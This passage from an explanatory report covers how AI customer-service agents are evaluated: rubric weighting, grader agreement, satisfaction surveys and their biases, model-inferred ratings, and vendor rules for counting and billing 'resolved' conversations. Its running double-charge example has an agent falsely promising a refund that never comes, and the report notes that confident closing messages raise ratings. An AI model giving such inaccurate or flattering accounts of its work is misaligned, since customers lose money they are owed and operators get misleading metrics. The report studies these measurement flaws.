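| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 26% | 0.81 | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 25% | 0.65 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.80 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.63 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.46 | 17% | 0.58 | 4% |

All the models except Llama completed more than 90% of tasks in both domains, so they lost most of their points on preferences. Claude had a higher task score in travel than in shopping but fewer perfect outcomes. Travel tasks average about 11 preferences and shopping tasks about five, so an agent has more chances to miss one in travel. DeepSeek almost matched Claude's task score in travel, but Claude satisfied every preference in 21% of tasks, compared with 13% for DeepSeek.

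The agents did worst on preferences that arise only when the agent mentions a feature. In shopping, no model averaged more than 0.3 on these preferences, but they make up only 7% of shopping preferences, so they hardly affect the task score. A second prompt told agents to decide at every step whether to ask the user something. It barely changed the task scores of the GPT and Claude models, but Llama's completion rate in travel fell from 96% to 23%. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer agents may do better. Real users may also behave differently from the simulated one.

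### Weights, gates and essential items

Suppose the agent had instead found a strawberry powder that met every preference except being dairy-free. The agent would score 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, for a product that could make the user ill.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure this problem as "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion and meeting all the others. When all weights are positive, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the smallest essential criterion's weight to the total weight. For the protein powder, it is 0.83.

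Long rubrics make the problem worse. The weights in the rubrics of Singh and colleagues add up to about 187 per task on average, so an agent that fails one criterion of the highest weight loses less than 3% of the available points. In practice the loss is often larger, because nearly 30% of the criteria depend on earlier ones, so a single misread chart can cause several failures. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, the accuracy of the final calculation accounts for about 10% of the weight.

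Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria than to more essential ones. However, a panel of five expert personas generated by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, so the finding may partly reflect the model's mistakes.

Weighting all criteria equally can also produce misleading scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that names Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria give a response credit three times for the same recommendation. Yang, Pan and colleagues instead have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, and they calculate weights from its choices. On six benchmarks, the resulting scores matched recorded preferences between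 responses better than equally weighted scores did.

A gate is a requirement that sets the whole score to 0 if the agent fails it. *Bank-World* (2026) uses gates for mandatory requirements in banking tasks. *CAP* (2026), a test of browser agents, uses a "gate-then-average" rule, which separates critical criteria from the rest. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for slide editing, describes a rule of this kind in which the score is 0 if any critical criterion fails and otherwise is the average of the non-critical criteria. It rejects this rule because it gave 0 to attempts that had made real progress. Its own formula gives critical criteria more influence but awards proportional credit.

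Whether an error should fail the whole task or only lower the score depends on the use. A payment with the wrong account number should fail, because nothing else about it matters. A misplaced shape on a slide should only lower the score, since a person can move it in seconds.

### How far graders agree with experts

The grader that applies a rubric is often a language model. To check theirs, Singh and colleagues had three experts grade one output for each of 50 tasks. The model gave the same verdict as an expert on 96.2% of criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Some agreement happens by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

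κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.962 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576), or 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is high partly because the criteria state the exact value or property to look for.

The grading model passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. If these errors are independent, an output that meets all 71 criteria has a 22% chance (0.979⁷¹) of passing every check. Singh and colleagues don't report how many outputs meet every criterion, because one minor miss or grading error would turn a task into a failure. The same error changes a weighted average very little.

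Agreement is much lower when criteria require judgement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians who assessed the same medical answers agreed on only 75.6% of criteria, with a κ of 0.51. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a model grader matched physicians slightly better than they matched each other, scoring 0.698 against 0.672 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the scores depended heavily on the grader. Two other graders gave scores that differed from OpenAI's published results for the same model by 6 to 27 percentage points.

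Differences between graders don't necessarily average out. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two model graders on 2,793 verdicts and found 600 disagreements, and Gemini 3 Flash was the more lenient grader in 75% of them. The grader in *Rubricon* (2026) gave matching verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

Overall scores also vary between graders, especially when graders write their own rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated and human scores for business cases were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

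Choosing between two outputs may be easier than scoring them with a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers chose between two documents, they picked the one of higher intended quality 67% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked the document of higher intended quality first 54% of the time. Chance is 50%. Choosing took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring with a rubric took 4.7 minutes.

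However, the better documents were also longer, and the researchers estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the preference method's advantage over chance. Without the effect of length, the method would be about 56% accurate, although careful legal work may need the extra length. Unlike a preference, a rubric also shows the team which criteria failed and therefore what to fix.

Experts also disagree about preferences. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time.

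### The case for and against partial credit

Graded scores provide more information from each run than pass/fail scores do. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) argues that a final pass or fail reveals little about partial progress. If a refund agent fails every run, its success rate doesn't show whether it can't find the order or finds it but can't issue the refund. The rate also stays at zero if engineers fix the first problem but not the second.

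Graded scores can also be more precise. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% in the tests by Singh and colleagues, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points over 200 tasks. A binary success rate of 73.3% over the same number of tasks would have a margin of about 6 points, and would need roughly six times as many tasks to be as precise as the graded score.

The main objection to graded scores is that they give credit for work nobody can use. A team could measure agent A's 0.9 very precisely, but A still wouldn't have made one correct payment. In the double-charge case, a rubric might give one point each for confirming the customer's identity, finding the order, recognising the duplicate charge, explaining the refund and issuing it. An agent that does everything except issue the refund would score 0.8, but the customer would get no money back. Partial work can even be worse than none, as when an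 agent cancels a flight but fails to book the replacement, leaving the traveller without a seat.

Gates and negative points can deal with such cases if the rubric's author foresees them. A simpler safeguard is to report full completion beside the graded score, as ACCORD and TheAgentCompany do. According to *AgentTime* (2026), the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit but counts a task as complete only at a score of 1.00. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, has no pass rule. For an agent that acts without supervision, the graded score can help engineers find what to fix, but the full-completion rate is a better guide to whether the agent is ready to use.

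Easy criteria can also inflate a graded score. Singh and colleagues separated the criteria that four earlier models passed reliably, which made up 45% of the total. The newest models met more than 95% of these. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% overall but 56.6% on the remaining criteria.

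## Satisfaction scores: surveys, thumbs and ratings inferred by a model

A satisfaction score summarises how people feel about an agent, one of its replies or the company behind it. An organisation can ask people directly or have a model estimate their satisfaction from the conversation. Most people don't answer when asked, and the answers depend on more than whether the agent solved the problem.

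### How each score works

The customer satisfaction score, or CSAT, comes from a question such as "How satisfied were you with this conversation?", with five boxes from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". SurveyMonkey's *CSAT calculator* (2026) gives the usual formula:

CSAT = answers in the top two boxes ÷ all answers × 100

In an example from SurveyMonkey's *How to calculate CSAT without reporting a number you can't defend*, 60 out of 100 people choose 4 and 25 choose 5, so CSAT, the share who choose 4 or 5, is 85%. Suppose ten of the other 15 choose 3. A team that leaves neutral answers out of the total would report 85 ÷ 90, or 94%, and a team that counts only the 5s would report 25%. CSAT can also stay the same when ratings improve, since it would still be 85% if every 1 became a 3.

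The Net Promoter Score (NPS) is based on asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to recommend the company to a friend or colleague. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, 7 or 8 are passives, and 0 to 6 are detractors.

NPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

NPS runs from −100 to +100. A company with 50% promoters, 30% passives and 20% detractors scores +30, the same as one with 30% promoters and 70% passives. NPS is also less precise than CSAT. With 100 answers, the first company's score has a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 7 for a CSAT of 85%.

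The NPS question is about the company, even when it follows a chat with an agent. Reichheld, Darnell and Burns point out in *Net Promoter 3.0* that people are asked it after online purchases, service contacts and hospital stays. *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites research by the consultancy Bain in which a 12-point rise in NPS corresponded, on average, to a doubling of a company's growth rate. That correlation doesn't show that a better support agent would make a company grow faster, and Bain later co-owned the NPS trademark with the article's author.

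The Customer Effort Score (CES) measures how easy a customer finds it to complete a task or use a service, according to O'Brien and Downie in *What is a customer effort score?* Some companies ask customers whether they agree with a statement like "The company made it easy to handle my issue". Others use a numeric scale, which Salesforce says often runs from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. Companies report the average or the share of favourable answers. On a 7-point scale where 7 is easiest, answers of 7, 6, 6, 4 and 2 average 5, and 60% are favourable if the company counts 5 and above. Some versions give the highest number to the greatest effort, so readers need to check which way the scale runs.

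Thumbs are the simplest measure:

approval = thumbs up ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down)

If users give 40 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down across 1,000 replies, approval is 80%, but it reflects only 5% of the replies.

| Score | What the question is about | When people usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| CSAT | The conversation | Just after it ends |
| NPS | The company | After a purchase or service contact, or at regular intervals |
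| CES | The effort of getting help | Just after the contact |
| Thumbs | Often a single reply | During the conversation |

The customer with the double charge might give 5 out of 5 for the chat, 7 out of 7 for ease and a thumbs up for the message promising the refund, but only 6 out of 10 for likelihood of recommending the shop, because of the double charge. None of these scores reflects the missing refund.

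### What missing answers do

Suppose 900 customers contact the shop, of whom 600 are satisfied and 300 are not. One in 10 satisfied customers answers the survey, compared with one in 20 dissatisfied customers. The shop receives 60 satisfied answers and 15 dissatisfied ones, so its CSAT is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%, although only 67% of the 900 customers were satisfied.

The same calculation works for any difference in response rates. Let s be the share of all customers who are satisfied, and let k be how many times as likely satisfied customers are to answer as dissatisfied ones. The survey score C is then

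C = ks ÷ (ks + 1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = C ÷ (C + k(1 − C))

If 80% of survey answers are satisfied (C = 0.8) and satisfied customers are twice as likely to answer (k = 2), the share of all customers who are satisfied, s, is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%. If dissatisfied customers were twice as likely to answer, k would be 0.5 and s would be 89%. Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't correct this bias. With k = 2, a survey with 75,000 answers would still show 80%, with a much smaller margin of error.

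A change in k can also look like a change in quality. If a new version of the agent shows the survey only to customers who confirm that it solved their problem, CSAT will rise even if the agent is no better.

A survey with a low response rate shows very little about overall satisfaction without assumptions about the people who didn't answer. At a response rate of 8% and a CSAT of 80%, satisfied respondents make up 6.4% of all customers. The true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 6.4%, if all the non-respondents were dissatisfied, to 98.4% (6.4% + 92%), if they were all satisfied. The width of this range always equals the share of customers who didn't answer.

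Neither extreme is plausible, so evaluators can learn more by working out how strong the bias would have to be to change a decision. If CSAT is 80%, satisfied customers would have to be more than four times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones before the true share of satisfied customers fell below half.

Response rates can be lower than 8%. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) analysed 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform, of which customers had rated only 5.55%. About 91% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5. If satisfied customers were twice as likely as others to answer, that share would be 83% had every customer answered.

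*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) covers 8,880 chats and phone calls at a consumer-goods company, where customers had rated 6% of the contacts. To compare these customers with the rest, the researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate satisfaction in every contact from 1 to 5. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for contacts with a customer rating and 2.91 for those without.

This suggests that dissatisfied customers were less likely to answer. However, both averages are the model's estimates, not survey results, and there are no ratings to check the 2.91 against. The model may judge unrated conversations less accurately, which could explain some of the gap. Both studies also come from Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of scoring and benefits if surveys look inadequate.

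Other vendors describe a different bias. Gonzalez, in *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score*, a help page from the customer-service company Intercom, says surveys often overrepresent extreme opinions. Cisco's *Overview of Auto CSAT* similarly says answers often come from people with good or bad experiences. If both groups answer more often, CSAT could be too high or too low. A company can measure the bias in its own survey by phoning a random sample of the customers who ignored it, as long as most of them agree to talk.

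### What moves a rating besides the outcome

According to expectancy-disconfirmation theory, which is influential in consumer research, satisfaction depends on how an experience compares with what the person expected. If two customers get a refund in three days, the one who expected it the same day may be disappointed, while the one who expected to wait two weeks is pleased. Scores can therefore fall when customers come to expect more, even if the agent performs as well as before. An agent could also get better ratings by promising refunds in five days and delivering them in three.

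Customers may also rate an agent highly for taking their problem seriously before anyone has solved it. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats in which the model's estimate differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. In 29 of them, the customer's rating was higher, typically because the agent had recorded the problem or passed it on. One customer who hadn't received a free sample got a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days, and gave the chat a 5 before knowing whether the reply would come.

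In another 23 chats, the agent was fluent and courteous but didn't finish the task. The model gave these chats high scores because of the agent's polished tone, but the customers didn't rate them highly. In one, a customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and the agent kept offering other guidance. The model estimated a 4 and the customer gave a 1. The researchers chose the chats because the scores disagreed, so the counts don't show how much tone affects ratings in general.

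How a conversation ends may affect its rating more than its length does. Potteiger draws on psychological research suggesting that people's overall rating of an experience depends heavily on their mood at the time, the most emotional moment and the end. A confident closing message that promises a refund could therefore raise a rating more than several minutes of careful work.

Effort and speed are harder to separate from the outcome. In Hong and Potteiger's chats, customers tended to give lower ratings when the model estimated that they had made more effort (a correlation of −0.54). Among the smaller group who answered a longer survey, higher estimated effort also correlated with lower ratings for speed (−0.40). But contacts that took more effort also tended to have worse outcomes, so these figures don't show how much ratings would improve if an agent were faster but solved the same share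 of problems.

Gonzalez says customers tend to rate AI support more harshly than human support, but gives no figures. Comparing a company's average ratings for the two wouldn't show whether this is true, because AI and human staff usually handle different cases. A fair test would give customers identical replies and randomly vary whether they were told that AI wrote them.

Some customers blame the agent for a rule it can't change. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer asks on day 40, an agent that correctly refuses will pass a state check but may get one star. To see how common different causes were, Hong and Potteiger had the model name the main driver of satisfaction in each contact. These are the results for the 8,144 contacts in which it was highly confident:

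| Main driver, according to the model | Share of contacts |
|---|---|
| Whether the problem was resolved | 25% |
| The channel or its automation | 17% |
| How the agent handled the contact | 11% |
| Product quality | 8% |
| Effort | 5% |
| Policy or compensation | 1% |
| No particular driver | 32% |

The model labeled 43% of contacts with a factor other than the outcome. The share labeled as policy would probably be higher at an airline or an insurer, where more customers ask for things the rules don't allow. These labels are the model's interpretation of transcripts, and the researchers did not test experimentally whether changing a factor would change the ratings.

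### Ratings inferred by a model

Because so few customers answer surveys, many vendors now use a model to estimate satisfaction in every conversation. The approach predates today's agents. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work in which researchers collected human ratings of conversations and fitted models to predict them.

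Intercom's CX Score, which covers both its AI agent, Fin, and human staff, is a current example. According to Gonzalez, it works as follows:

1. The customer starts a conversation, each side replies at least twice, and the conversation closes.
2. A model analyses what the customer could see. It doesn't receive internal notes, linked tickets or records of automated workflows.
3. The model looks for clear signs of good or bad answer quality, high or low effort, strong emotion, and praise or criticism of the product or company policy. Without a clear sign, it marks the factor as neutral.
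4. It considers the factors together, without fixed weights, and gives a rating from 1 to 5.
5. The company's CX Score is the share of rated conversations that received a 4 or a 5.

Intercom's model-inferred ratings cover far more customers than a survey, but not all of them. They leave out customers who give up after one message and conversations in which the model finds too little evidence for a rating. Intercom also suggests that companies tag conversations whose scores they disagree with and filter them out of reports. If staff look mainly for scores that seem too low, this will inflate the average.

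The score's definition can change as well. Intercom's *CX Score is now more actionable than ever* (2025) announced additional scoring criteria and began rating short conversations that were previously unscored. A change in a company's score around that date may reflect the new method instead of better or worse service.

The vendors use different standards to build and check their models. Cisco trains its model on a company's own survey answers, call transcripts and operational data. It requires at least 250 surveyed contacts and retrains the model every 30 days. Intercom's *CX Score* (2026) describes checking the model against support professionals' reviews of thousands of conversations. ServiceNow's *Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM* describes a model trained on labels from the company's own experts, with 75% accuracy in English and 67% in Japanese. ServiceNow advises removing any survey from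 the transcript first, because the model is likely to copy the customer's score.

Agreement with experts may be easier to achieve than agreement with customers. Intercom required an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Potteiger tested GPT-5.4 against customers' own ratings on the fundraising platform. When the model estimated that a customer was dissatisfied, it was right 51% of the time, and it found 31% of the customers who gave a rating of 3 or lower, for an F1 of 0.39. The tests used different models and conversations, so they aren't directly comparable. But an expert reading a transcript has the same information as the model, while the customer also knows things that aren't in it.

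Accuracy figures can hide this weakness. GPT-5.4 agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a conversation was satisfactory, but 91% of the ratings were favourable, so a program that called every conversation satisfactory would have done just as well. Dialpad, which sells phone software, advertises 87% accuracy for its CSAT predictions, which is impressive only if far fewer than 87% of its customers' callers are satisfied. Cisco expects its predictions to fall within one point of the survey answer. On the fundraising platform, a program that always predicted a 4 would have been that close for at least 91% of ratings.

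Potteiger's estimates still matched customers' ratings better than sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of the customer's messages. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.36. The estimates were also useful for comparing large groups of conversations. Conversations that the model scored as 5 had an average customer rating of 4.7, and those it scored as 1 had an average of 2.0.

Individual scores are less reliable. One donor wrote politely that a donation had gone out twice and that the refund had not come. The donor gave a rating of 1, but the model estimated a 4.

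In the consumer-goods study, the model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with customers' ratings in chats. Hong and Potteiger also report a correlation of 0.91 after excluding every chat in which the estimate and the rating differed by at least two points. Removing the largest disagreements will raise almost any correlation, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new conversations. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the model could identify those chats by itself.

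Companies use inferred scores mainly to learn about customers who don't answer surveys, but they can check the scores only against those who do. Even if a model's scores agree closely with the survey answers of the 6% who respond, they could be wrong for the other 94%.

The other problem is that a model trained to predict survey answers will also reproduce their mistakes. In the double-charge case, a perfect model would predict the same five stars that the customer gave. Predicted ratings therefore don't show how often satisfied users actually had their task done, which matters even more if a company uses the ratings to train its agent.

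### What users report beyond completion

A rating of one conversation also leaves out much of what it is like to use an agent over time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

The researchers collected 1.1 million posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026. A language model selected those in which people described their own experience. GPT-5 mini then identified what mattered most to the writer, such as affordability or privacy, and whether the agent had met or fallen short of that value. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 also described a result of using the agent.

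| What the post described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76% |
| Whether the agent did the task, and how well | 18,646 | 68% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 35% |
| The work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29% |
| Harm or the risk of harm | 1,026 | 11% |

People mostly liked what the agent delivered, but most were negative about what running it required. The researchers sorted the values into six groups, including dependability, cost and access. Posts about supervision were mostly negative in all six.

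The posts also describe what supervising an agent involves. One person kept getting permission prompts for things they had already requested. Another had to keep a browser window open to approve each step because the approval messages never appeared. Supervision caused less trouble when people could set a rule in advance or check the result afterwards. For example, one user let the agent work freely but required a person to approve every outgoing message.

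The agent could also cost money when it had no task to do. One user discovered that it was using a paid model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. A thumbs up on a completed task would not reflect that cost.

The percentages partly reflect what people choose to post about and how the researchers defined the categories. Few people post about supervision that causes no trouble, and a category defined as harm or expected harm will contain few positive posts. The table therefore doesn't show that 71% of users find supervision a burden. Only about 4% of the posts that described a result were mainly about supervision, although others may have mentioned it in passing.

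The sample consists of early adopters who chose to post on Reddit, and one person may have written many of the posts. The labels also contain errors. The researchers checked them on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories, and the reviewers could see the model's labels before making their own decisions. Agreement was high overall but lower for some rare categories.

Each post also received only one result label, so the study can't show how many people were happy with the finished work but tired of supervising the agent. A company could find out by asking its users about both, and by asking again after several weeks of use.

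## How customer service conversations are counted as resolved

Few customers answer surveys, but support software records how every conversation ends. Companies therefore often judge a customer service AI agent by its resolution rate, the share of conversations that count as solved by the agent without a human under a stated rule. Some vendors also charge for each resolved conversation. Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce each use a different rule, but all three can count a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying.

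### Containment, deflection and resolution

Containment is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human, whether or not the agent solved the problem. Deflection is a looser term for contacts that staff didn't have to handle, and it can include customers who read a help article instead of writing in. Both measure how much work the agent kept away from staff. If the agent tells a customer who was charged twice to wait for next month's statement and the customer gives up, the conversation counts as contained even though the shop hasn't refunded the extra charge.

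A resolution rate should not count conversations that left the customer's problem unsolved. In practice, vendors start with the contained conversations, those that never reached a human agent, and remove the ones that show some sign of an unsolved problem, so the rate depends on which signs they can detect. In Knight (2026), *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, the industry analyst Zeus Kerravala says companies should judge agents on whether they met the customer's need "across the full journey". That would include a phone call a week later, which a rule based on a single chat would miss.

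### The rules at Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution for its AI agent, Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped", and assumed when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the business $0.99 for either kind, at most once per conversation.

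Sher also covers the less obvious cases:

- A frustrated customer who simply leaves after an answer counts as an assumed resolution. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff, Intercom doesn't charge.
- If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.
- If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, there is no resolution, because Fin's last message wasn't an answer.
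- If an employee joins after Fin has answered, the resolution stands unless the customer had asked for more help.
- If the customer asks for a person, Fin requests some details first and the customer goes quiet, the conversation can still count as resolved. This conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the document that Intercom doesn't charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

The bill can also include conversations that the agent didn't resolve. Intercom charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business set up to end in a handoff to staff.

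Zendesk, another seller of customer service software, introduced three tiers on 18 May 2026:

- **Assisted escalation:** the agent helped, for example by confirming the customer's identity, but a human finished the job.
- **Contained resolution:** the customer didn't ask for anything more, but the conversation failed a check by a language model.
- **Verified resolution:** the customer didn't ask for anything more, and the conversation passed the check.

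After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, the model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. The first two tiers don't use up the business's paid allowance. The name of the middle tier, contained resolutions, is misleading because it covers conversations that the model did not accept as resolved. Adding contained and verified resolutions together therefore measures something close to containment.

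Under Zendesk's earlier rules, one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices counted as separate interactions. Some automatic replies that suggested help articles could also count as resolutions if the customer clicked the link and nobody wrote anything more for 72 hours. This amounts to counting deflections as resolutions, because a click doesn't show that the article helped.

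Salesforce began charging per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent in July 2026. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, obtained the exact rule from the company. A conversation costs $2 if it meets three conditions:

1. It has at least two turns of messages between the customer and the agent.
2. The customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative.
3. The conversation ends without escalation to a human, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

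Salesforce treats a conversation as resolved if the customer says nothing more for two hours in a messaging channel or ten minutes on a voice call. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Salesforce said it has "no visibility" into why people leave.

In its launch announcement, Salesforce makes the broader promise that there is no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rule Martin reports, that is true only if the unhappy customer gives negative feedback or asks for a human before leaving.

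Sierra has no single public rule for counting a conversation as resolved. It agrees on the criteria for each outcome with each client in advance, so a shop can insist on proof that a refund went through. As a result, two Sierra clients' resolution rates may not be comparable. Sierra usually doesn't charge for escalated cases.

| What the customer does | Intercom | Zendesk since May 2026 | Salesforce |
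|---|---|---|---|
| Says the answer helped | Resolved | Verified if the model agrees | Resolved |
| Goes silent after an answer | Resolved | Verified or contained, depending on the model | Resolved after 2 hours, or 10 minutes by voice |
| Goes silent after a clarifying question | Not resolved | Depends on the model | Resolved if there were two turns |
| Asks for a person and reaches one | Not resolved | Assisted escalation | Not resolved, unless final feedback is positive |

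### One set of conversations, five rates

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations and escalates 300 of them to staff. In 200 others, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In 450, the customer stops replying after the agent gives an answer, and in the last 50, the customer stops replying after the agent asks a clarifying question.

A language model then reads the 650 confirmed and assumed resolutions and rejects 90. Of the 560 remaining customers, 80 contact the shop about the same problem through another channel, such as the phone.

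| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | (200 + 450 + 50) ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Confirmed and assumed resolutions | (200 + 450) ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| The same, after the model's check | (650 − 90) ÷ 1,000 | 56% |
| The same, without customers who recontact the shop | (560 − 80) ÷ 1,000 | 48% |
| Confirmed resolutions only | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |

The agent's work is identical in every row. Most of the difference comes from the 450 customers who went silent after an answer. If q is the share of them whose problem the agent solved, and every confirmed resolution is genuine, the true rate is

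20% + 45% × q

This gives 60.5% if the agent solved the problem for nine in ten silent customers, and 42.5% if it did so for half. The log doesn't contain q, so the shop has to find it another way.

Even the 48% could be wrong. It could be too low because the model may have rejected some conversations in which the customer was happy, or too high because some customers with unsolved problems may have given up without contacting the shop again.

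A stricter rule that counts only resolutions the customer confirms isn't always more accurate. It leaves out customers who got what they needed and left without saying so. The confirmed rate can also rise if the agent starts asking "Did that help?" at the end of every chat, even if it solves no more problems than before.

### What silence can mean

A customer who stops writing may have the answer, or may have been interrupted, decided that a small refund isn't worth the effort, switched to the phone, or gone to another shop. In the double-charge case, the customer stopped writing because the agent said the refund was on its way.

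In a 2026 poll of 1,001 US adults, more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before giving up (Tangermann, 2026, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*). Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll, and people don't always do what they tell a pollster. But if a caller does hang up after three minutes without complaining or asking for a person, the conversation could count as resolved under Salesforce's rule.

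Customers who had a bad experience may also avoid the agent next time. Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the survey covered 3,566 customers. Intercom deducts a resolution when a customer returns, but only if they return to the same conversation. If the customer phones instead, the original resolution still counts unless the business itself links the call to the chat.

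The length of the waiting period also matters. If a refund takes five days to reach a card, two hours of silence from the customer is weak evidence that the problem was resolved. A 72-hour wait is better, but it still ends before the customer could know whether the refund arrived. Waiting a month would catch more failures, but the vendor couldn't send a final bill until then, and more of the returning customers would have a new problem.

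AI's measured effect on repeat contacts can depend on the time window. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba in which generative AI helped human customer service staff. The researchers counted customers who returned within ten minutes separately from those who returned between ten minutes and three days later. In one of five groups of staff, using the AI raised the rate of returns within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points but had no clear effect on the rate of later returns.

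### Why a text check can't find the refund

Zendesk's model check can catch failures that a rule based on customer silence misses. If a customer asks how to cancel an order and the agent explains how to track it, the model can detect that the answer doesn't fit the question, even if the customer never complains.

Nothing in the text of the double-charge chat looks wrong, so a model evaluating it would probably accept it. Intercom would count the chat as a confirmed resolution, its strongest category. Zendesk would probably count it as a verified resolution after 72 hours, and Salesforce would charge $2 for it.

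Only the payment system shows that the refund is missing, so a better model wouldn't help. When a request should change a record, a business can add a state check like the one in tau-bench and, for example, count a refund conversation as resolved only if the refund exists. A question about how to use a product may leave no record to inspect, so a text check may be the best evidence available until the customer comes back.

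These errors are also probably more common in some topics than others. A text check is most reliable for questions the agent can answer completely in words, such as the shop's opening hours. It is least reliable for refunds, cancellations and repairs, where a false resolution harms the customer most.

### Paying by the resolution

Vendors argue that this pricing moves risk away from the buyer. A business that pays per message or per employee pays the same whether or not the agent works. With a price per resolution, it pays nothing for conversations the agent hands back to staff, and the vendor earns more by improving the agent. Salesforce's flat $2 also covers any actions and data queries in the session, which it would otherwise meter separately. A buyer can therefore estimate the bill from the number of conversations and the expected resolution rate. Salesforce told Martin that it chose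 fixed rules to minimize disputes, and that it can supply full transcripts if a client contests the count.

Salesforce Ben, a news site that covers Salesforce, points out that the company pays for the computing in every conversation, including those it can't bill for. An agent that talks at length and then hands the customer to a person therefore loses money for its vendor.

The same incentive can also work against the customer. Once an agent has given an answer, its vendor is paid if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and usually isn't if the customer reaches a human. A vendor could raise its income by improving the agent or by making the option to request a human harder to find, and neither the fee nor the resolution rate would show which it had done.

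For the 1,000 conversations, the business would pay $643.50 (650 × $0.99) under Intercom's rule. About $168 of that would be for the 170 conversations that the model rejected or that led to another contact. Salesforce's rule could also count the 50 customers who went silent after a question, so the bill could reach $1,400 (700 × $2). If the agent solved 480 problems, the business would pay $1.34 per solved problem under Intercom's rule and up to $2.92 under Salesforce's. It would also pay its own staff to deal with the 80 customers who came back.

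Buyers have complained about how resolutions are counted as well as about the price. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) is a post on Intercom's community forum by an employee of a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks. It describes what happens when a machine breaks down while people are queuing. Fin sometimes gives the venue a wrong answer with several steps to try. The company's staff want to step in as soon as they see this, but if they do so before the customer asks for a person, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it. To avoid the charge, they would have to watch a stressed customer work through useless instructions.

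During a server outage, the company's staff told customers they were already fixing the problem, and bosbeest says each reply cost about a dollar.

Intercom has the rule because, without it, a business could avoid paying for a correct answer from Fin by having an employee add a quick message afterwards. In the forum, Intercom's staff suggested improving the help articles and switching Fin off during outages. One of them also agreed that Intercom shouldn't penalise a business for stepping in to help its customer. Another participant proposed that Intercom waive the charge whenever a business's employees take over, and investigate only businesses where this happens unusually often.

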